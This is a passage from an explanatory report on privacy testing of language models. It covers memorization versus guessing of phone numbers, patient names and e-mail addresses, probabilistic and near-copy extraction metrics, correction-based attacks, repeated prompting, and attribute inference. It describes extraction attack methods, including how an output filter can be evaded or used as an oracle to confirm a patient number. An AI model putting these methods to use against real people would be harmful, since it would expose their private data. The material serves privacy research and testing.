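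In a final test, Luo and colleagues gave no hints and asked for lists of e-mail addresses or phone numbers. About 0.28% of the phone numbers that the largest model generated were real, or 2,074 numbers. They consider the privacy threat negligible, and it is if the attacker wants a particular person's number. But each of those real numbers could cause its owner the trouble that Fernando had, whether the model had memorized it or guessed it by chance.

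### The limits of the overlap test

A high overlap doesn't prove that a model guessed. The model may have memorized Calder's Gmail address even if it could also have worked it out from her name, and the test would then exclude a real instance of memorization. The close match between the trained and untrained records suggests that this didn't happen often in these models, but it can't show whether it happened in any individual case.

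The test can also miss hints that do not share an unbroken run of characters with the answer. If Calder's address put her surname first, the part before the @ sign would score only 0.6, even though her name contains every letter of it. "Epilepsy" has almost no overlap with the name of the drug she takes, yet a model can easily infer one from the other. Health and other attributes therefore need a different baseline. A correct answer with low overlap is strong evidence of memorization only when nothing else in the prompt makes the answer likely.

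It is also unclear how far the low hit rates apply to current systems, although the method is safer to apply to them. The models tested follow the designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and divide their capacity among at least 61 languages. In the main test, the largest recovered nearly five times as many e-mail addresses as the smallest, and leading systems in 2026 are much larger than either. Luo and colleagues say their conclusion was supported when they repeated earlier experiments on e-mails from the energy company Enron with the English-language model GPT-J, but that model has only 6 billion parameters.

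Luo and colleagues also leave out fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller collection of specialized text. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own letters, which are confidential, unlike most web pages. The developer usually trains the model on each letter several times.

### Names in hospital letters

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation with 26,306 discharge summaries from a German university hospital. The researchers fine-tuned models to read a patient's history and write the follow-up plan. The histories contained names, but the plans did not need any. To simulate an attacker who has part of a summary, the researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the name. In a stronger version of the attack,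 they also supplied the name's first character.

They ran the same attacks on the original models, which had not been trained on the letters. The table gives the stronger attack's results, counting every correct answer, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
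| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The original Gemma 3 12B got 90 names right without having seen any of the letters, while the fine-tuned version got 70. Without the first column, a tester would conclude that the fine-tuned model had leaked those 70 names. Fine-tuning increased the count in four of the models and reduced it in the three largest. In the smallest Llama model, the count rose from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Repeated training runs of that model gave an average of about 46, with a standard deviation of 26.

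The baseline matters even more when matches are counted loosely. When Szep and colleagues accepted any name that appeared anywhere in the collection, the original Llama 3.2 1B matched 3,974 different names, and the fine-tuned version matched 4,453. Nearly nine-tenths of the apparent leak was there before the model was trained on any hospital data, probably because many patients and doctors have common names.

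Szep and colleagues still found signs that the models had learned from the names, because fine-tuning raised the probability that a model gave to the correct ones. Some of that increase could come from learning how German discharge summaries are laid out, including where a name is likely to appear. To measure how much, a tester would need similar letters that the developers had kept out of fine-tuning. How often a name appeared in the letters explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it, so a hospital could not protect its patients just by removing the most frequent names.

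These results do not show that fine-tuning always makes a model leak more. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, and changing the whole model might lead to more memorization. But a low count is less reassuring here than for web text. A name that a model has actually memorized from a discharge summary can reveal that the person was a hospital patient, a fact that may not appear on any public page.

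The attack's success also depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. The fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B recovered one name when given only the preceding text, and 91 when also given the name's first character. Longer excerpts helped too, especially when increased from 25 to 50 tokens. An attacker with half of a patient's letter is a realistic threat inside a hospital, where many people handle partly anonymized records. The one-name result is a better guide to the risk from a member of the public using a chat window.

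### Biographies planted in the training data

With ordinary training data, testers have to work out afterwards what a model could have known. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled this in advance by training same-size pairs of models, with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary English web text, and the other trained on the same text with extra documents inserted, including biographies. They randomly assigned each biography to be left out or inserted between 1 and 256 times.

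This gives a tester two controls. The biographies with zero copies show how often the model gets a fact right without having trained on it, and the matching model shows how well an otherwise identical system does on the same biographies. Wei and colleagues also searched the original text for anything that matched their insertions and removed 7,540 documents, because a biography meant to appear once might otherwise have appeared five times.

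The biographies contain both guessable and unguessable facts. Wei and colleagues filled a template with nine attributes, including a name, a nationality, a birthday and a long random identifier. They chose names to suit the nationalities, so a model can often infer a nationality from a name without having memorized the biography, but it has practically no chance of guessing the identifier. A tester can also vary what the attacker knows, for example by giving the model only a name or everything up to the missing fact. A high score with the fuller prompt is weak evidence of the risk from a stranger who has only the name.

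Wei and colleagues found that memorization depends on how often a detail appears relative to the size of the training data. A password that appears once is more likely to be memorized by a model trained on 100 billion tokens than by one trained on 500 billion. Models can also forget details that appear early in training and never again. Both results suggest that a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens is unlikely to retain a phone number mentioned only once. But commercial models are also much larger than the models studied, which makes memorization more likely, and an old business listing may have many copies across the web.

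### Tracing a number to its source

When someone complains that a chatbot is giving out their number, the simplest check is to repeat the question with web search off, in a new conversation and from an account with no files or saved notes. If the number appears only when search is on, it probably came from a web page, and the assistant may show which one. If it appears only in the original user's account, it probably came from the context. If it still appears with search off and an empty context, it must come from the model's weights or from chance.

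A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a few failures don't show that it hasn't memorized a detail. If a model gives the number in 1% of its answers, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all miss it. It takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

As a control, a tester could ask for the phone numbers of pharmacies that do not exist. If the model gave Fernando's number for those too, it could not be recalling a page about the pharmacy in question. It would be using the number as a default, though it might still have learned that default from an old listing. With an open model, the tester can also compare the probability of the number with the probabilities of similar numbers. A general preference for certain digits should make many similar numbers more likely, whereas a memorized number should stand out, as Carlini and colleagues' planted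 number did.

Searching the training data is more direct. Anyone can do this with a public collection such as mC4, but only the developers can do it for Gemini or ChatGPT. The search must cover the different ways people write a number, with and without the country code or spaces. A match shows only that the model could have memorized the number. Luo and colleagues' models had trained on all 49,000 of those records but reproduced almost none of them. If a thorough search finds nothing, memorization is very unlikely.

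Telling memorization from guessing still requires comparing the match with a model's guesses about records it never trained on. The cleanest comparison is with a second model trained without the record, but that is usually too expensive for a single complaint. Similar records from after the end of the model's training data can be used instead, as long as they are equally easy to guess. If the model does no better on the old records than on the new ones, it is probably guessing.

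Developers have to plant test records before training, so planting can't resolve a complaint about a finished model. Records planted beforehand can still show what that model tends to memorize. If a developer inserted random phone numbers once each and could never recover any of them, the model is unlikely to have memorized a real number that appeared once.

In Fernando's case, Google and OpenAI could each search their training data for his number. If both found it beside the name of a business, an old listing would be the likely explanation. If neither found it and the models still produced it with web search switched off, Hernández-Orallo's explanation would be the best remaining one.

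## How close to a full disclosure is an almost correct one?

Suppose a tester has ruled out guessing, and a model completes Ruth Calder's patient number as KD-5520-7814 when the true number is KD-5520-7314. Most published tests would score this as a failure to extract anything, the same as if the model had produced unrelated text. But one wrong digit leaves very few numbers to try. How close the output comes to a full disclosure depends mainly on how many possibilities remain and whether the attacker can find out which one is right.

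### A yes-or-no test

Researchers call the standard test discoverable extraction. A tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and gives the model the prefix. The model continues it by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if

greedy continuation of the prefix = suffix

with every token identical. Greedy decoding gives the same result every time, so one attempt per passage is enough. The test is cheap, and developers often report its results when they release a model.

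Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example of training text that greedy decoding fails to reproduce. They prompted Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, with the start of a training passage. The model's first choice was correct for 36 tokens in a row. The correct 37th token was its second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different token and never returned to the original text. If that one token had been correct, the model would have completed the rest without a mistake.

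Many chatbots sample from the model's probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely token. Under one common setting, which limits sampling to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, Pythia would produce the whole suffix exactly in 16.2% of attempts.

### More than one attempt

If a model produces the suffix with probability q in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

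1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. The number of attempts an attacker needs is therefore

n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

For the Pythia passage, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of success. A tester can calculate q without running them, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token.

The greedy test extracted 1.3% of 10,000 passages from the Enron e-mails from Pythia 2.8B, and with unlimited attempts the rate reached 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The higher figures are worst cases, and an attacker with few attempts extracts far less. If a passage counts as extracted only when the attacker has at least an even chance of seeing it, matching the greedy rate on Pythia 2.8B takes more than 17 attempts per passage. The greedy test can therefore understate how much a patient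 attacker will extract, though it can also overstate what an ordinary user will see.

More attempts also give a model more chances to produce the right text by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked this with spam e-mails that the model had not trained on. After 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of the spam e-mails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The comparison is imperfect because spam is not much like office e-mail, but the gap is large.

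Repeated attempts help less when a model has memorized a passage well. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) made ten attempts per prefix on several open models. One of them, Comma, reproduced the next 50 tokens in 2.15% of attempts, and at least once in ten attempts for 3.1% of prefixes. Passages that Comma reproduced at least once therefore appeared in about seven of the ten attempts on average.

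### Allowing a few errors

Hayes and colleagues also define a version that accepts near copies. The tester chooses a way to measure the distance between two texts and a tolerance, ε. A passage is (ε, n, p)-discoverably extractable if

Pr(at least one of n continuations is within distance ε of the suffix) ≥ p

The two usual measures are Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ, and Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. KD-5520-7814 is at a distance of 1 from the true number by both measures. If the model left out an early digit, all the later ones would shift, so Hamming distance could count most of them as wrong, while Levenshtein distance would count only one or two edits.

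To find the risk from a single attempt, a tester would add up the probabilities of every acceptable continuation:

near-copy risk = sum of P(v | prefix) over every continuation v within distance ε of the suffix

There are far too many near copies to add up their probabilities one by one. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, over a trillion continuations differ from the original in at most two places. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. The resulting total is a lower bound because the search can miss some near copies.

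The experiment used 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The sampling rows count any passage that the model has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of generating.

| Test | Passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Greedy, exact copy | 0.61% |
| Greedy, up to five edits in 50 tokens | 1.62% |
| Sampling, exact copy | 1.42% |
| Sampling, up to five edits in 50 tokens | 2.57% |

The most permissive test finds about four times as much leakage as the standard one. Lucky guesses don't explain the difference, because the rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training.

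An exact-match test can miss passages that a model is able to reproduce almost word for word. For 1,289 passages of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B had no chance of producing an exact copy under the sampling rule, but at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a near copy of each. For one passage, that chance was above 85%. The differences were typically a space beside a dash or a variant spelling, which hardly matter in a novel, but in a hospital letter all five permitted edits could fall within the patient number and make it wrong.

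### Counting corrections

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure how much help a model would need to get a passage exactly right. Their measure, k/n-correction, looks at a suffix of n tokens and counts

k = number of positions where the model's top choice, given the prefix and all the correct tokens before that position, is wrong

A passage that passes the greedy test has a k of 0.

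An output can have every digit wrong and still be only two corrections away from the full number. The paper's example is the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789", with each digit treated as one token. Given "Alice's ID is", the model prints 000 000 000. If someone changes the first digit to 1, the model continues correctly with 23 456 but ends in 666. If they also change the first of those sixes to 7, it finishes correctly with 89. k counts these corrections, so it is 2 here.

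An older metric, k-extractability, measures only how much of the text a model must be given before it completes the rest perfectly. It would classify "Alice's ID is 123 456" as a safe prompt because the greedy continuation is 666, even though one correction is enough to get the remaining digits.

Chen and Shokri tested Pythia models on 7,000 training passages from seven collections, including computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia. They used the last ten tokens of each passage as the suffix and everything before them, always more than 100 tokens, as the prefix. The results for Pythia 6.9B were:

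| Corrections needed in ten tokens | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 44.7% |
| 6 to 10 | 26.1% |

The model needed no corrections for 44.2% of the code passages but only 1.3% of the passages from biomedical papers. Without the code, the average share of passages needing no corrections would fall from 10.5% to about 5%. Among models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones needed fewer corrections on average.

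### Are 90% of passages really partly memorized?

Chen and Shokri describe the 89.5% of passages that need at least one correction as partially memorized, which goes further than their evidence. The group includes passages where the model got only one token in ten right, and a few where it got none. More importantly, they measured k only on text the model had trained on. A model that correctly predicts half the tokens in ordinary text would have an average k of 5 on passages it had never seen, which is about the average they found for most of their collections. The trend with model size has the same weakness, since larger models are also better at predicting new text.

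*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a model exactly reproduces passages from its training data and similar passages written later. OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token suffixes for about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and about 1.8% of the later ones. Predictable wording could therefore account for about a quarter of even the perfect matches, and probably for a larger share of the matches that need several corrections.

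They turn the comparison with similar unseen passages into a formal test:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen passages)

If the model gives a training passage a higher probability than any of 99 unseen passages, the p-value is 0.01, and the passage's predictability is unlikely to explain the result. This test becomes very sensitive with longer suffixes. For 50-token passages from books, a probability of around 10⁻²⁷ from Llama 3.1 70B could be enough to show memorization, although nobody would ever see the model print such an improbable passage. Cooper and colleagues would call a passage "extractable" only if it passes this test and is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

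*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. Those estimates use stricter definitions, so they do not directly contradict the 90% figure, which is better understood as the share of passages that the standard test would classify as safe. Some of those passages are unsafe, perhaps including many of the 18.8% that need only one or two corrections.

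Chance matches are much rarer for contact details than for ten-token snippets. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) fine-tuned a gap-filling language model on some of the Enron e-mails. With the prompting method that worked best for addresses, the model recovered 6.33% of the e-mail addresses it had trained on and 0.11% of those it had not.

### Supplying the corrections

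An attacker does not know which tokens the model will get wrong. At each step, Chen and Shokri's attack compares the 20 most probable tokens and favors one to which the target model assigns a much higher probability than a small reference model does. *TRAP* used a similar comparison to measure memorization, but this attack uses it to choose each token. The attack has one attempt and succeeds only if all ten tokens are correct.

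| Corrections needed | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Greedy decoding would, by definition, score 100% in the first row and zero in the other two. For Pythia 6.9B, the attack's success rates imply that it recovered about 55 passages out of 7,000 that greedy decoding could not. But because the attack re-evaluates every token, it also got some passages wrong that greedy decoding gets right, and it recovered slightly fewer overall. An attacker could run both methods but would then need a way to tell which answer was correct.

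The attack works only if the service reveals token probabilities and the attacker has both a reference model that divides text into the same tokens and the text that comes before the secret. The reference model is easy to get, since Pythia 70M worked against a model about 170 times its size. The other two conditions rule out most people who use a chatbot. A hospital clerk who has a copy of Ruth Calder's letter with the patient number blacked out would have the text, but might not have the probabilities. Providers can make the attack harder by returning fewer probabilities.

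These experiments show that recovery is possible, but give little evidence of how often it would work on private records. The passages contained no sensitive personal information, but Chen and Shokri still call any extraction without the owner's consent a severe privacy breach. This applies the strict consent view to lines of public code.

### How many numbers are left to try

Suppose an attacker has a nine-digit number and knows that exactly k digits are wrong, but not which ones. The number of possibilities is

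(ways to choose k places out of nine) × 9ᵏ

since each wrong digit could be any of nine others.

| Wrong digits | Candidates left | Bits unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2,916 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 61,236 | 15.9 |
| Nothing known beyond the format | 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 |

The same count applies to Chen and Shokri's corrections. If Alice's number needs two corrections, the attacker can choose the two places in 36 ways and replace the model's first choice at each place with any of nine other digits, which again gives 2,916 candidates. One of them is her number, even though the model's own answer was nine zeros. Measured as exposure, an answer that needs two corrections still reveals more than 18 of the 29.9 bits. The model's probabilities can reduce the search further, because they show where its first choice was least probable.

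A check digit can narrow the list of possible corrections without any outside information. Canadian social insurance numbers have nine digits, and the last one is calculated from the other eight by a public rule. If one digit is wrong, only one replacement at each position makes the number valid, which leaves nine candidates instead of 81.

The list is more useful to an attacker who can check it. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can verify phone and credit card numbers independently, so getting a number after several attempts can be as useful as getting it at once. Anyone could call 81 phone numbers in an afternoon. If a bank locks an account after three wrong entries, however, the attacker has a 3.7% chance of finding the right number among 81 candidates and a 0.1% chance among 2,916. For Calder's patient number, one wrong digit out of eight leaves 72 candidates. That is a serious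 leak if the hospital has a telephone line that confirms which number goes with which name, and a much smaller one if it does not.

An attacker sometimes needs only part of the number. If a call centre asks for just the last four digits of a nine-digit number, and the one wrong digit is equally likely to be in any position, those four digits are all correct in five cases out of nine.

### Asking again in different words

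*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker gains by varying the question as well as repeating it. It describes attempts to extract the e-mail addresses of 308 people in the Enron collection from GPT-J, using different wordings, random sampling and different examples in the prompt. The table shows the best result from a single query per person, then the share of people whose address appeared at least once across all queries.

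| What the attacker has | One query | Many queries |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 2.6% | 14.0% (256 queries) |
| The name, and other people's names and addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% (440 queries) |
| The name, and text that came before other people's addresses | 8.8% | 28.9% (768 queries) |
| The text that came before the person's own address | 15.6% | 39.0% (256 queries) |

The paper also gives the last figure as 33.6%, without explaining the difference. Across all the attacks, extra queries raised the success rate by 1.4 to 5.4 times.

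Phone numbers were much harder to extract. With only a name, the rate rose from 0.2% to 0.5%, or from one person to two out of 436. With the preceding text, it rose from 4.1% to 11.7%. These results are a better guide to memorization, because a name reveals less of a phone number than of an e-mail address.

An attack counts as a success here if the correct answer appears anywhere among hundreds of outputs. The attacker still has to find it, and Nakka and colleagues suggest sending an e-mail or calling the number. They also simulated an attacker who does this and uses the confirmed addresses to improve the next round of prompts. Average success rates for the four prompt wordings they tried rose from 4% to 7% at the start to 8% to 11% after ten rounds. Checking answers therefore also helps an attacker extract other people's details.

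Fine-tuning raised the model's many-query leak rate with only a name from 14.0% to 58.1%. Szep and colleagues saw no consistent increase in their larger models, so the effect probably depends on the data and the training method. Nakka and colleagues report results only for base models, which are not trained to refuse requests for personal details.

### Details that surface later

An almost correct disclosure can become a full one under the same attack, because developers keep training their models. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron e-mail addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on that text. They saved the model after each 10% of training and tested every saved version with 25,000 random prompts.

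Some addresses did not appear in the output of the model version that had just trained on them, but did appear in the output of a later version. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments. Training on text that resembled the address, such as another address with the same first name, usually triggered it. They found 177 addresses memorized this way, and all but ten stopped appearing when they removed the text with matching names and repeated that stage of training.

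Other people's data can have the same effect when a developer retrains from the same starting point. Borkar and colleagues extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of their collection and 283 from one trained on all of it. Among people whose addresses were in every version, the number exposed rose more than sevenfold between the smallest collection and the largest, although their own data had not changed.

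Removing some people's data can also expose others. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, retrained the model and ran the same prompts, which produced new addresses. They had to repeat the process for four rounds before no more appeared. Models retrained without any deletions produced fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs did not explain the result. The original model had already assigned the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, so they had been close to extraction from the start.

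E-mail addresses may be especially prone to these effects because, unlike random patient numbers, they share first names and domains. Some of the addresses that appeared late could also be guesses. But a similar pattern appears in other systems. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers removed the tenth of records most exposed to membership inference, and previously safe records became exposed in their place. Researchers call this the onion effect. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that it also occurred with five methods for making a model forget data.

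Deletion may not protect the person who asks for it either. If the hospital retrained its model without Calder's letter, someone who had kept access to the old version could compare the two, and the differences would indicate what had been removed. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) showed that such comparisons can increase leakage of the deleted data even when the developer retrains from scratch.

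A test result applies to only one version of a model. A tester who records near misses as well as exact matches will know which details to check first after the next update.

### Why filters miss near copies

Some developers try to prevent leaks by blocking any output that matches the training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of a set length, such as ten tokens, that appears in the training data, the filter blocks it and the model chooses another.

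The models got past the filter without being prompted to, by misspelling a word, changing the punctuation or writing "&" for "and" and then continuing the memorized text. Even without the filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorized passages when they counted near copies, though they warn that their similarity score can both overcount and undercount. They also tested the filter in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which at the time blocked matches of about 150 characters. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game Quake, but when they translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot completed the function with French names.

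An exact-match filter has further problems with a patient number. Calder's number might take up only eight tokens, so a model could print it correctly in a new sentence without matching any ten-token sequence from her letter. A shorter limit would catch the number but would also block many ordinary phrases. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues' main filter stored only sequences that appeared more than once in the training data, so it would leave out a letter that appeared once. Borkar and colleagues' models memorized some addresses even though each address appeared only once.

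If the filter did recognise the letter, it might change a single digit and print KD-5520-7814. An attacker with the text of the letter could then use the filter to find the right number, by asking the model to repeat the letter with each of the 72 numbers that differ from the printed one by a single digit. The one that the filter blocked would be Calder's.

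## When does revealing one attribute expose a person?

A model that correctly prints a patient's ID number has almost certainly trained on it. The patient's diagnosis is much easier to guess, because anyone who knows which drug she takes can narrow it down to a few conditions. A good medical model should be able to do the same for a patient whose records it never saw. Attribute inference, which means working out one fact about a person from others, is therefore both an ordinary part of medicine and a privacy attack.

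*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a 36-year-old patient. If the patient has a cough and is losing weight, a model should suggest tuberculosis. If the patient has only high blood pressure and knee pain, a model that suggests tuberculosis may be repeating that patient's own record. The output is the same in both cases and may be correct in both.

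A model may need to memorize very little to reveal a diagnosis. Suppose half of the people who take Calder's drug have epilepsy. A reference model not trained on her letter would give epilepsy a probability of one half. By Morris and colleagues' measure, a model that gave it a probability of one would have memorized only one bit about her, compared with 36 bits for her patient number. Yet she could lose a job if the model revealed her diagnosis, while a stranger might have no use for her patient number.

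### Learning about one person from others

Medical research regularly leads to inferences about people who never took part in it. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), ten privacy researchers give the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Scientists had established before he was born that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. The researchers argue that this inference does not violate his privacy, and that calling it a violation would define science as a privacy attack.

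In a dispute about the 2020 US census, Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the 2010 data as with data that the Census Bureau had protected using differential privacy, a formal way to limit how much any one record affects the published data. They concluded that the protection might be inadequate. Bun and colleagues replied that the method had learned only how surnames and neighbourhoods relate to ethnicity. The prediction for a voter could change if the voter moved across the country, even though the voter's ethnicity would stay the same.

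The same reasoning applies to people who did take part. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of Rick, a smoker who joins a study of smoking and cancer in the early 1950s and whose insurer then raises his premiums. The study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so he would have paid more either way. Under the rule in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the person's own information caused it. NIST's definition makes the same distinction. A stricter rule like Dalenius's would forbid nearly all useful statistics, as *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points out.

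The main reply is that Rick's insurer still raises his premiums. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) argues that a model of a whole population can be accurate enough to compromise an individual's privacy, even if that individual's data barely affected it. An attacker would never pay for a multimillion-dollar genetic study, but once somebody publishes the results, the attacker can use them for free. In an example from *Inferential or Differential* (2012), someone queries a database and learns that women in a certain postcode have HIV. Anyone who knows Alice's sex and postcode can then infer from other people's records that she has HIV.

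Bun and colleagues are right that deleting Rick's record would not have helped him. Their rule is therefore a good test of whether a model leaked his record, but not of whether he was harmed. The discovery about smoking justified the harm to him because it saved many lives. A model that helps employers screen out people with epilepsy may have no comparable benefit. The number of people behind a pattern also matters. If only two other women in the database lived in Alice's postcode, a pattern based on them would nearly disclose their records.

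### What a model adds to a guess

Survey statisticians have long filled gaps in their data by imputation, which means estimating a missing answer from the answers a person did give:

imputed value = the value t with the highest P(t | the person's known attributes)

An attribute-inference attack has the same goal, but the attacker also has a model trained on the person's record. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much the model helps the attacker. They trained small neural networks on tables of personal data. One network learned from 50,000 Texas hospital patient records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knew the other facts in each record and tried to work out which patients were Hispanic.

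In three of four settings, three of the four attacks Jayaraman and Evans first tried did worse than guessing the most common answer for everyone. They then set a more realistic task, in which the attacker picks the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 candidates. About 28% of patients were Hispanic, so random picks would be right about 28% of the time. The table shows the share of correct picks by how many similar records the attacker already had.

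| Records the attacker had | Imputation alone | Imputation and the model's outputs | Imputation and the model's internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records learned almost nothing more from the model. With only 50 records, imputation did worse than random guessing, and access to the network's internal values doubled the attacker's success rate. Most users of a commercial chatbot see only its outputs, but anyone who downloads an open model can inspect its internal values.

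Those values also picked out about 76 patients whom imputation had rated as unlikely to be Hispanic, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. Neither removing such patients from the training data nor using differential privacy substantially reduced the risk. Jayaraman and Evans attribute most of the leakage to general patterns among patients, which the network would still have learned from other people's records.

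These were small networks, and the figures say little about current language models. But the experiment separates two quantities that a tester could easily confuse:

what the model adds = success with the model − success without it

what the person's record adds = success on people in the training data − success on similar people outside it

A model can make it much easier to guess something about a person even if it never trained on their data. For example, it could help Ruth Calder's employer guess her diagnosis without having trained on her letter.

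### The control comparison

*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces Anonymeter, a free tool that makes the second comparison. It tests synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. The tester sets aside some of the real records as controls and trains the model on the rest. An attacker who has the synthetic data and part of each real record then tries to guess a missing attribute.

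The tester runs the same attack on training records and control records. Since the model never saw the controls, any success on them must come from patterns in the population. The risk is

R = (success on training records − success on control records) ÷ (1 − success on control records)

If the attacker is right about 34% of the training records and 30% of the controls, then

R = (0.34 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.06

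The attacker is right about 340 of the 1,000 patients in the training data, or 34%, but would have been right about 300 of them even if the model had not been trained on their records. Training exposed the other 40, about 6% of the remaining 700. A tester who reported only the 34% would greatly exaggerate the leak, while reporting only the 6% would leave out the 300 people whose diagnoses the attacker also knows.

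Because of the denominator, the same gap raises R more when the success rate on controls is already high. Giomi and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 90% of training records and 80% of controls. Its success rate on training records could have been at most 20 points higher than on controls and was 10 points higher, so R is 0.5.

With 100 patients in each group, a difference between 34% and 30% could easily be chance, and it takes about 1,000 in each to be reasonably confident it is real. Anonymeter therefore reports a margin of error. It also discards any attack that does no better than random guessing, because a bad attack makes leaky data look safe. Even a good attack gives only a lower bound on the risk, since another attacker might do better.

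To use this comparison on a language model, a hospital would need control letters from the same departments and years as the training letters. If the controls came from a later year, new drugs or a new letter template could make them harder to guess, and the difference would look like memorization. R is an average, so it wouldn't show whether all 40 of the newly exposed patients had rare conditions.

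### Six tests on a health-record model

Tonekaboni and colleagues studied EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records without names. Each record is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, and the model predicts which codes come next instead of reading and writing ordinary text. The researchers designed six tests, assuming that an attacker could only send prompts to the model.

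| Test | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compared the codes the model generated with the patient's real ones | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest were mostly routine laboratory results |
| Sensitivity | Removed a sensitive diagnosis from the prompt and checked whether the model generated it | Success rose with the length of the prompt |
| Probing | Trained a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's embeddings | Results close to chance |
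| Membership | Looked for signs that a record was in the training data | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changed the patient's age and repeated the prompt | Similar predictions at similar ages in the cases discussed |
| Subgroup | Looked separately at patients with very rare codes and patients aged 85 or over | Two rare codes that needed a closer look, and no memorized cases among the oldest patients |

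The trajectory test shows why similarity is a poor measure of harm. For 3,000 patients in the training data, the researchers generated hundreds of possible continuations and compared 100 predicted codes with the real ones. The best predictions were for short records full of common tests with normal results. Reproducing a whole page of normal blood tests could do less harm than revealing one HIV diagnosis.

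The sensitivity test covered infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, substance abuse, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. The researchers flagged a patient if the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. The table gives a score for how well the model ranked patients, followed in brackets by the number of patients flagged. The score is the probability that the model rates a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

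| Diagnosis | Demographics only | 10 codes | 20 codes | 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
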